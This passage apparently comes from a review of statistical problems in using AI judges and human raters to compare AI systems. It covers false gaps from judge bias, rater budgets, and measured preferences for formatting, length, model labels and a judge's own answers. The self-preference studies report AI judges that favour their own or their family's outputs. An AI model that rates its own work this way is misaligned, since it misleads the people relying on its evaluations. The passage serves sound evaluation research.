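
With a kappa of 0.81, a judge can therefore still produce a false gap of up to 19 percentage points. Even with a kappa of 0.95, the false gap can reach five points, and with 1,000 answers from each system, a gap that size would be significant about 60% of the time. An evaluator needs a higher kappa for reassurance in a larger study, so no fixed cut-off can establish that a judge is reliable enough.

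Simple percentage agreement is no more reliable. Arawjo found that when bias was large, the same percentage could occur with either a low or a very high false positive rate. Even perfect agreement does not show that a judge is accurate on the answers people did not check. A judge that grades 5% of answers incorrectly has about a 21% chance of matching human raters on all 30 answers in a random sample.

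### How large the simulated biases were

The threshold formula uses the standard deviation of the differences between two systems' scores (*s*), while Arawjo measures bias in standard deviations of the true scores (*σ*). If *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same questions, and the judge makes no random error, the conversion is:

*s = σ√(2(1 − r))*

When *r* is 0.5, *s* equals *σ*, and Arawjo's three bias sizes can go straight into the formula. The standard deviation of the true scores was 1.14 points on the five-point scale and 0.12 on the continuous scale. The last three columns give the false positive rates that the formula predicts if the judge favours one system by the amount shown:

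| Bias | On a 1–5 scale | On a 0–1 scale | 60 questions | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 *σ* | 0.03 points | 0.004 | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.07 *σ* | 0.08 points | 0.008 | 8% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.30 *σ* | 0.34 points | 0.036 | 64% | 85% | almost 100% |

Arawjo calls the three sizes mild, moderate and severe. At these sample sizes, a mild bias does little harm, but a severe one ruins the comparison, even though it is only a third of a point on a five-point scale.

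Arawjo concludes that researchers should never base significance tests on uncorrected judge scores alone. The simulations show that a good agreement figure does not justify doing so. They do not show that most such tests are wrong, because that depends on how often real judges have biases of each size. Arawjo modelled the judges' errors on documented ones, such as a preference for longer answers, but set the size of each bias in the simulation, so only measurements of real judges can show which row of the table is typical.

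Arawjo also ran simulations with real judges' scores. They used four datasets of items, including app store reviews and translations, that both people and several AI models had already scored. Arawjo treated one model's scores as "system A" and another model's scores for the same items as "system B", so the true difference between the systems was zero. Tests for comparing two systems found a significant difference 57% to 86% of the time. The rate was 79% for a paired t-test and 57% for a t-test that treated the scores as separate samples. This fits the earlier calculation that pairing makes a study more sensitive to bias as well as to real differences.

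These rates are much higher than those in the fully simulated data, but the comparison was a deliberately severe test. An evaluator would normally use the same judge for both systems, so the judge's general harshness would cancel out. The result is a good reason not to compare scores from different judges, but it provides little evidence about how often one judge favours a particular system.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

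Researchers can also build a real difference between models into a simulation and see how much data a study needs to detect it. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated evaluations in which people label items, for example by saying how toxic a comment is, and the better model is the one whose labels are closer to the human labels.

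For each item, a program by Homan and colleagues draws an average opinion and a spread of opinions, then draws ratings from a group of imaginary people. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the people's, which makes A as good as a model can be. For Model B, the researchers shift that distribution by a chosen amount. To calculate a p-value, the program mixes the two models' responses together, which removes any real difference, and checks how often the mixed data produce a gap as large as the original one. Since B is worse by design, the p-value should approach zero as the data grow. The researchers found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures of performance.

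Google researchers used a similar simulator to study how an evaluator should divide a limited budget between the number of items and the number of raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes thousands of combinations, with 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item. It reports that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if divided well, but a poor division could give unreliable results even with a larger budget.

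The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on what the evaluator measures. For accuracy, meaning how often a model matches the majority vote, Korn and Welty recommend more items with fewer raters each. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. A single rater will disagree with that majority 40% of the time, a panel of five 32%, and a panel of 21 about 17%. Each extra rater improves the label only a little, while an extra item tests the model again.

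If she instead wants to know whether a model reproduces the range of human opinion, she needs more raters per item. A three-to-two vote for "toxic" is almost as likely when 80% of people find a comment toxic (20%) as when 40% do (23%), so five ratings reveal little about how divided people are. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that a measure of the whole range of opinion needed the smallest total budget in these experiments.

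*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Google's post, states the result more narrowly. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on *at least one* measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item. An evaluator who has already chosen a different measure may need many more ratings, or do better with fewer raters per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's result that, under particular assumptions about comparing two systems, labeling new items is better than adding labels to the same ones when the budget is large enough.

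The results for large panels also depend on an assumption about how those panels would rate each item. In the two datasets that Homan and colleagues describe in detail, only five people had rated each item. The researchers could see how ratings varied across a whole dataset, but no dataset had enough ratings of a single item to show how a hundred people would have divided on it, so they assumed the ratings would follow a flexible version of the bell curve.

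### Following raters from one item to the next

These simulators treated ratings of different items as unrelated, although one person usually rates many items. Pandita and colleagues dropped that assumption in the study of multi-level annotator modelling described earlier, by resampling real ratings.

The same 123 people had rated all of the chatbot conversations for safety, and their ratings were resampled in two ways. One method drew a new set of raters for every conversation, which ignores each person's habits. The other drew one set of raters and kept their ratings of every conversation in the sample. With 5,000 ratings and 40 raters per conversation, the second method represents a study in which 40 people each rate 125 conversations.

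Keeping track of the raters generally raised the p-values. The effect could be large when the difference between the models was small. Here are the smallest budgets that gave a significant result when the researchers had scrambled 20% of the worse model's responses:

| Measure | New raters for each conversation | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25,000 ratings | Not significant even with 50,000 |
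| F1 score (combines two kinds of error) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Average error in the share of raters choosing each label | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of conversations on which each model is closer to the raters | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The increases are approximate because the researchers tested only certain budgets. The pattern fits the formula for effective sample size, which implies that a fixed group of raters can provide only limited information. Consistent with this, the best number of raters per conversation for measuring the average error rose from 40 to 100 when the researchers scrambled 30% of the responses and kept track of raters.

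One model was worse in this study, so the finding was correct even though the p-value was too small. But the p-value overstated the chance that another team with different raters would get the same result.

The study's results only partly fit the advice about how to divide a budget. For accuracy on social media comments, the smallest sufficient budget worked best with one rater per comment, as Korn and Welty's rule would suggest. For accuracy on chatbot conversations, the smallest sufficient budget worked best with 40 raters per conversation when the researchers scrambled 30% of the responses. This difference may come more from the datasets than from the tasks. Only about five people had rated each social media comment, so a simulated panel of 100 contained each of them about 20 times. When Pandita and colleagues cut the chatbot dataset to five raters, its results began to resemble those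 for the comments.

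## Controlled experiments on AI judges

Arawjo chose how biased the simulated judges would be. Researchers measure bias in real judges by changing one feature of an answer that shouldn't affect its score, keeping the content the same, and seeing how much the judge's verdicts change. Florence could take one of system A's answers, add headings and bullet points without changing the wording, and show a judge both versions. If the versions are equally good, a fair judge should call a tie or pick each about half the time.

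Researchers have run controlled experiments on AI judges that vary the order of the answers, their formatting, their length and the name of the system that supposedly wrote them. Testing whether a judge favours its own model's answers is harder, because researchers cannot change which model wrote an answer without changing the text.

A mistake in preparing the answers can look like a bias in the judge. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test of whether judges could recognise made-up answers in Turkish and English. A length limit had accidentally cut one model's made-up answers to a few words, which produced a spurious but statistically robust gap of 32 points between the languages.

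### Order and formatting

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges, all now old models, between April and June 2025. An AI model wrote pairs of answers to 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. The two answers in each pair were meant to be equally good, but only one had a given feature, such as formatting. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the answer without it. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the answer with the feature.

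| Judge | Preference for formatted text | Preference for longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Order had almost no effect when the two answers were identical, with no judge preferring either position by more than 0.04. But identical answers are an easy test, because the correct verdict is clearly a tie. Soumik also gave the judges 400 pairs of real answers, asked about each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, which suggests that order decided its verdict on about one pair in six. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that some favoured the first answer and others the second. If Florence shows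 A first in half of her comparisons, a preference for either position cancels out.

Formatting mattered much more. One version of each answer used Markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other put the same content in plain paragraphs. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position cannot explain the scores in the table.

Headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik checked whether people shared the judges' preference for them. Soumik and one other person read 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human figure comes from only 60 choices, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 70%. This is enough data to show that the most extreme judges differ from these two readers, but not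 enough to show that the judge at 73% does. The preference also depended on the subject. Claude chose the formatted version every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing. Soumik accepts that judges may be responding to a real advantage of formatting in technical answers.

### Length or quality

The same doubt is harder to settle for length, because longer answers often contain more. A judge that prefers them may simply be right.

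Soumik used two kinds of pairs to separate the explanations. In the first, an AI model padded answers without adding facts, raising their average length from 64 words to 178. In the second, Soumik cut thorough answers of about 485 words to 40% of their length. A judge influenced only by length should choose the longer answer in both tests, while one influenced only by quality should choose it only in the second. All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, but they split on the padded answers. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the padded version, which suggests that they reward length for its own sake.

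The negative scores for Claude and GPT-4o are weaker evidence. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance unless the model rated most of the pairs as ties. The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score the pairs by actual length.

An older approach is to correct for length after the judging. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots, introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024 to do this. But a better system may write longer answers because they include more useful content, and correcting for length can then remove credit it deserves.

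If system A's answers are always longer than system B's, A could be winning on quality or on length, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind can't settle which. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* concludes that removing bias using comparisons alone always depends on an assumption about how much of the difference is due to quality. To avoid that assumption, an evaluator needs other data, such as answers with trusted scores or pairs of answers that differ only in the feature suspected of causing bias.

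Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared AI judges against a human baseline. AI models and clinicians answered medical questions submitted by community health workers in Rwanda. Six other clinicians and five AI judges then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The researchers reported how the odds of a higher rating changed when an answer was one standard deviation longer, or when it came from the rater's own group, meaning the same model family for an AI judge and other humans for a clinician.

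| Rater or judge | Odds ratio for length | Odds ratio for own group |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.57 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1.66 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. If an answer had a 50% chance of a rating above a given level, an odds ratio of 1.20 would raise that chance to about 55%, and one of 3.38 would raise it to about 77%.

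The study did not experimentally vary answer length, so longer answers may have received higher ratings partly because they were better. However, the judges and clinicians rated the same answers, so better quality alone cannot explain why length was associated with so much higher ratings from Gemini than from the clinicians. Gemini might have given more weight to completeness than the clinicians did, but its ratings for irrelevant content suggest that it rewarded padding. Every judge except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant material, but the judges were not as lenient about missing information.

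Raters' preference for their own group is more ambiguous. Clinicians showed the strongest preference, but other clinicians' answers may have suited Rwandan health workers better. Overall, Gemini gave far higher ratings than people did, and GPT-5 gave far lower ones, but those differences mostly cancel out when systems are compared.

### What the debiasing strategies gained

Soumik compared nine ways of asking the judges for a verdict. The most successful used a rubric and instructions to reason step by step, presented each pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The table compares this method with a simple prompt, using human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench (a set of chatbot conversations) and the earlier test of padded answers.

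| Judge | Agreement with people, simple prompt | Agreement, combined strategy | Preference for longer text, simple prompt | Preference, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

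The gains in agreement for Claude and Gemini Flash remained significant after a correction for testing 20 combinations of judge and strategy. But under the same strategy, four of the five judges shifted towards longer answers, and Claude's preference for formatted text rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. The estimates of these shifts are imprecise, but an evaluator who measured only agreement would have seen a clear improvement in Claude and missed that its favouritism had not decreased.

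Asking for step-by-step reasoning alone had more effect on the formatting preference, cutting it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. No strategy reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge.

Asking GPT-4o to judge each pair in both orders lowered its accuracy on LLMBar from 73% to 62%. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Disagreements between the two orders counted as ties, which are always wrong on that test. For Florence, a tie is less harmful than a win for the wrong system, because it gives neither system an advantage.

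### Names and other stray information

Experiments that put false model names on text avoid the dispute about quality, because the text itself stays the same. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for each title when the posts had no names, the right names or the wrong names.

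Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time when they carried no name, 11% when they carried its own name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time when they carried no name, 60% when they carried its own name, and 18% when they carried Gemini's. Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed less, by at most 12 points out of 100. These estimates are rough because there were only ten titles and three judges, and they may reflect particular models' reputations in 2025.

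Newer models may hold similar views. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude Opus 5 assuming that code OpenAI's Codex had not yet written would contain a bug.

Hiding the names removes this effect but not the judges' bias toward their own posts. Without names, ChatGPT gave its own posts 50% of its votes, Claude 47% and Gemini 45%. If the three judges had agreed about which posts were best, those shares would have added up to 100%. They added up to 142%, so at least one judge must have overrated its own posts.

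An earlier score can also influence a judge. Some systems revise an answer several times, and the judge may see the previous draft's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) ran about 192,000 evaluations of fixed texts with and without an earlier score, and the ratings of seven of the eight models shifted. Such a shift would distort Florence's comparison if the judge saw earlier scores for only one system's answers.

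### When a judge prefers its own model

AI judges can favour their own answers without knowing who wrote them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found a significant self-preference in GPT-4. It suggests that familiarity is the cause. A model may give higher ratings to text it would have been likely to write itself, and if so, hiding which model wrote each answer won't prevent the bias.

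The counterargument is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To test this, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores in a regression, which in simplified form is:

*judge's rating = judge's harshness + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + random error*

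The slope measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from related models. For example, if the slope is 0.8, the self-bias is 0.25, and two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

Three trained people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than predicted.

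This method can still misclassify quality as bias when the human scores contain random error. Suppose a judge's own answers really are better by 0.2, and half of the variation in the human scores within each group of answers is random. The advantage raises the judge's ratings by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. But the random error halves the slope that the regression estimates, so only 0.08 is attributed to quality and the other 0.08 is counted as self-bias. Averaging three people's ratings reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

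Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use other AI models as the reference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and acknowledges that better models might have given more accurate measurements. If the reference models share some of a judge's biases, the comparison will miss some of that bias.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models favor their own answers. Each model answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They showed each model its own answer beside an equally good one, in both orders, and measured how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose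 a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, a self-preference of −0.23. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others' answers. Judges that were good at recognising much better answers were not reliably fairer.

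Two features of the design make these figures less certain. The reference models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defined equal quality, so some pairs classed as equal probably differed in quality. Three experts who grouped similar answers agreed with the automatic classification about 80% of the time on difficult cases.

The other weakness is the baseline, which Yang and colleagues expected to remove the effect of general preferences for style and length. Their definition counts every baseline pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders scores one out of two, whichever answer it favors. The baseline therefore measures the judge's consistency and not its preferences. If LongCat favors a style that it also writes in, the method counts that as self-preference. This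 would make no difference for Florence, because A would still gain an advantage from having its own model as the judge.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) looked for favouritism outside the laboratory by comparing human and AI-assisted peer reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers written with AI help 0.34 points higher than the human reviews did, and other papers 0.24 points higher. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for its quality, and subtracting one gap from the other controls for AI-assisted reviews giving higher scores overall. The remaining difference of 0.10 points had a p-value of 0.058, which is weak evidence of favouritism.

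### False alarms from scales with a top and a bottom

Subtracting one score gap from another to compare a judge's bias across systems can mislead, because a judge cannot raise the score of an answer that already deserves the top mark. If a judge adds a point to any formatted answer but the stronger system's answers already deserve the top mark, an auditor might conclude that the judge rewards formatting only in the weaker system, although it applies the same rule to both.

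*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) measured how often rounding and the limits of a rating scale make one feature's effect appear to depend on another, though in audits of AI models' answers rather than of AI judges. It constructed data in which the effects of different features simply added up, then rounded the results to the whole numbers allowed by each scale. A test for dependence between the effects should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate was higher in 19 of 20 settings. The test was working properly, because rounding and the ends of the scale do make the effects unequal in the recorded scores. It would be a mistake, however, to infer that the model had treated the cases differently.

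A judge that avoids one end of the scale also distorts measured effects. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment and compares their responses with those in a control condition. One judge gave the control responses an average of 0.29, while another rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.21. They ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the second judge's high baseline shrank many of the measured effects and reversed them for Claude models, which had the lowest control scores.

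A ceiling on the rating scale can also make equally good systems look different. Suppose the top score is 5, and all of A's answers deserve a 4, while half of B's deserve a 3 and half a 5, so both systems should average 4. If the judge is one point too generous to both systems, A's average rises to 5 but B's rises only to 4.5, because B's best answers already deserve the top score.

Researchers can check whether the limits of the rating scale explain a result by looking only at scores away from its ends. Kapetanovic and colleagues did so for the effect of earlier scores, which had mostly lowered the ratings. Where the original averages lay between 3 and 4.5 on a five-point scale, ratings still fell by 0.23 points on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling did not fully explain the drop. In *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, Lee and Lee (2025)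 review the problem across economics and policy research and recommend statistical models built for limited scales, including logit models, over simple subtraction.

### Which effects are large enough to mislead

We can compare these effects with the thresholds for a false finding once both are expressed as changes in win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, each of Soumik's preference scores changes a win rate by half the score. The self-preference figures from Yang and colleagues need no conversion if the judge is as consistent about its own answers as about other answers. The last column shows how many comparisons between equally good systems would give each effect an even chance of producing a significant result.

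| Effect | Shift in win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Order, all five judges | up to 2 points | at least 2,400 |
| Formatting, GPT-4o | 5 points | about 380 |
| Formatting, the other four judges | 20 to 38 points | fewer than 30 |
| Length, Llama and both Gemini models | 12 to 22 points | 20 to 70 |
| Own answers, LongCat-Flash-Chat | 31 points in its own favour | about 10 |
| Own answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 points against itself | about 20 |
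| Own answers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 2 points in its own favour | about 1,700 |

Thirteen of the models that Yang and colleagues tested could recognise a much better answer at least 80% of the time. Nine of those had a bias for or against themselves of more than 9.8 points, enough to mislead a study of 100 comparisons. All thirteen except DeepSeek-V3-0324 had enough bias to mislead a study of 1,000. Asking judges to choose a winner on five separate qualities reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four of the most biased models. It worked best on LongCat, which still had about 9 points of bias, enough to mislead a study of roughly 110 comparisons.

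The table shows the worst case, in which every pair has the full contrast and the answers are equally good. Real systems often format their answers alike, and a judge may ignore formatting when one answer is clearly better. But if a judge's preference for formatting is 0.7, A needs a formatting advantage in only 9% of 1,000 comparisons to reach the threshold.

For ratings, dividing the logarithm of an odds ratio by 1.81 gives an approximate effect in standard deviations. In the Rwandan study, Gemini's preference for its own family is about 0.28 standard deviations and GPT-5's is about 0.11. If the two systems' ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.20 with 100 questions and 0.06 with 1,000. Assuming that neither preference reflects better answers, Gemini's would be a problem with either number of questions, and GPT-5's only with 1,000.

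Smaller biases matter when the true difference is small. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version of a system succeeds on 65% of tasks, two points more than the old one. The judge's ordinary errors shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points. If the judge is also three points less likely to pass the new version's correct answers, that bias removes another 1.95 points, and the new version appears to be 0.25 points worse. Between two equal systems, a false gap of 1.95 points would be statistically significant about 15% of the time with 1,000 answers from each system and about 80% of the time with 10,000.

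## Human raters: effects of labels, length and failed blinding

Researchers often check AI judges against human ratings, but people have biases too. If human raters and a judge both overrate long answers, comparing them shows only how much their length biases differ, and the judge will look less biased than it is. The clinicians in the Rwandan study also gave slightly higher ratings to longer answers.

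### Labels that name the author

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 different styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of those styles. They showed 556 people five pairs of passages each and asked which passage in each pair better matched the intended style. Each pair had one passage from the English translation of Queneau and one by GPT-4. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

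| Labels | People who chose the AI passage | AI models that chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The gap between the last two rows, which measures the effect of swapping both labels at once, is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 points for AI models. The labels are the obvious explanation, because the passages were the same in every group. Among people, the AI passages scored 7.5 points lower with correct labels than with no labels, and 6.2 points higher with swapped labels. Even a 6.2-point shift would give a study of about 250 comparisons between equally good systems a 50% chance of a false finding.

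The confidence intervals for people are as narrow as if all 2,780 choices were independent, although each person made five. If choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals should be about 18% wider, which is far too little to put the 13.7-point shift in doubt.

Some people may have deferred to Queneau's reputation and not to human authorship as such, because the labels described one passage as "written" by Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other as "generated" by GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with two other pairs of labels, "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human" and "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The shift was about as large both times. But they tested only AI models in these replications, so nobody knows how far the figure for people would fall with neutral labels.

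One exercise was to avoid the letter "e", a rule that readers could check. The translation obeys it, and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. AI models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% with swapped labels, while the share of people choosing it fell from 39% to 18%. Those last two percentages come from only 64 people, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that a human label made people forgive the mistakes. On the Cockney exercise, where readers have to judge what sounds authentic, people moved 11.6 points towards GPT-4's version when it carried the human label, and AI models moved 67 points.

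### Chatbots against physicians

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly compared chatbots' answers to medical questions with those of physicians. The best-known of these studies, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used 195 questions drawn at random from a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians answer the public. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers, shown in random order and without names, and the chatbot's answer was preferred in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. The raters judged 45.1% of the chatbot's answers to be empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

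The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. When someone asked whether splashing bleach in an eye could cause blindness, the physician wrote that it would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot began with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, and listed the symptoms that would need urgent care. A reader could prefer the chatbot's answer because it is more useful, kinder, or seems to have taken more effort.

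Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length could have raised the empathy ratings, and that the raters were coauthors, which could have biased them. There were also only five raters. If they shared the work equally, each made 117 evaluations, and a correlation of 0.1 within each rater's choices would give a design effect of 12.6. The chatbot's lead over an even split would still be almost four standard errors. Ignored correlation is therefore a poor explanation for the result, and a preference for long answers shared by all five raters is a better one.

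### Changing the stated author

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 of the same questions to test the text and the label separately. They showed each participant one question and one answer, and said that a physician or a chatbot had written the answer, whether or not that was true. The analysis covers 1,454 people, who gave ratings from 1 to 5.

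| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

People preferred the chatbot's text regardless of the label, and they also preferred text labeled as a physician's, even when the chatbot had written it. Labeling each answer with its real author therefore reduced the chatbot's measured lead in trust by almost half, from 0.82 points when both answers had the same stated author to 0.46 points.

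These participants had no stake in the outcome, so the chatbot's advantage in the original study can't be due entirely to raters who were also authors. But the physicians' answers were still the short ones from Reddit. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed attention checks, including anyone who could not say who had supposedly written the answer. That left 978 people who saw a physician's label and only 476 who saw a chatbot's. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot-label group, and those who remained may have differed in how they felt about chatbots.

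### How much of the gap is length?

Ayers and colleagues looked for an effect of length by setting aside the physicians' shorter answers. The preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4% against physicians' answers above the median length, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Length might account for 16.6 points of the chatbot's 28.6-point lead over an even split, but this comparison alone does not establish that.

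That figure could be too high, because physicians who write more may also give better advice. It could also be too low. The longest quarter of physicians' answers included any of 62 words or more, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168, so most of these long answers were probably still much shorter than the chatbot's.

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared AI and clinician replies to messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. Thirty members of the public rated their satisfaction with the replies, giving the AI an average of 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.05. The AI's replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' averaged 254. Satisfaction was higher for longer clinician replies but was not significantly associated with the length of the AI's replies.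 Kim and colleagues suggest that people may be dissatisfied with extremely short replies.

Their data can't establish that length matters for clinicians but not for AI. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with an increase in satisfaction of 0.23 standard deviations for clinicians and 0.10 for the AI, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors, judging from the published p-values. Even a precise figure for clinicians wouldn't show how satisfaction would change if they wrote as much as the AI did. The average AI reply was longer than the average clinician's reply by six times the standard deviation of the clinicians' reply lengths, so there were few replies of similar length to compare.

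Readers can find an answer too long and still rate it above a shorter one on other qualities. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated length on a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and AI answers averaged 3.4, or slightly too long. The patients still rated the AI answers as more complete and more empathetic.

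In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026), Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues showed 224 people in Germany two answers to one question from a health forum. A physiotherapist had written about 55 words in two short paragraphs, and ChatGPT had written about 290 words with numbered sections, bullet points and detailed exercises. On overall empathy, 86% of participants rated ChatGPT's answer higher. The largest effect was on whether the length was appropriate. Schulz and colleagues call length and structure a confound, and conclude that their data can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of better communication.

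Everyone read the same two answers, so the survey measures opinion about that pair very precisely but provides only one example of how AI and physiotherapists compare. Adding participants would not have changed that. Everyone also read the physiotherapist's answer first. Schulz and colleagues think this order, if anything, worked against the AI, but a detailed answer could just as easily look better straight after a brief one.

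Researchers can control length when they generate the answers. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. This removes the confound, but the study then no longer tests the chatbot's usual answers, and a chatbot that usually writes 200 words may do worse, or better, when limited to 50. A fuller test would have both the chatbot and the physicians write short and long answers to the same questions. Length would still be harder to isolate than the author labels that Ruben and colleagues varied independently of the real author, because changing an answer's length also changes what it says, while changing its label does not.

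For the same reason, the label experiments can't be used to work out how much of the gap reported in another study comes from labels or from length. They show that a label changes ratings, and by how much for particular readers and texts, but the effect may differ with the task, the wording and the raters. Haverals and Martin's figures for people varied widely from one style to another.

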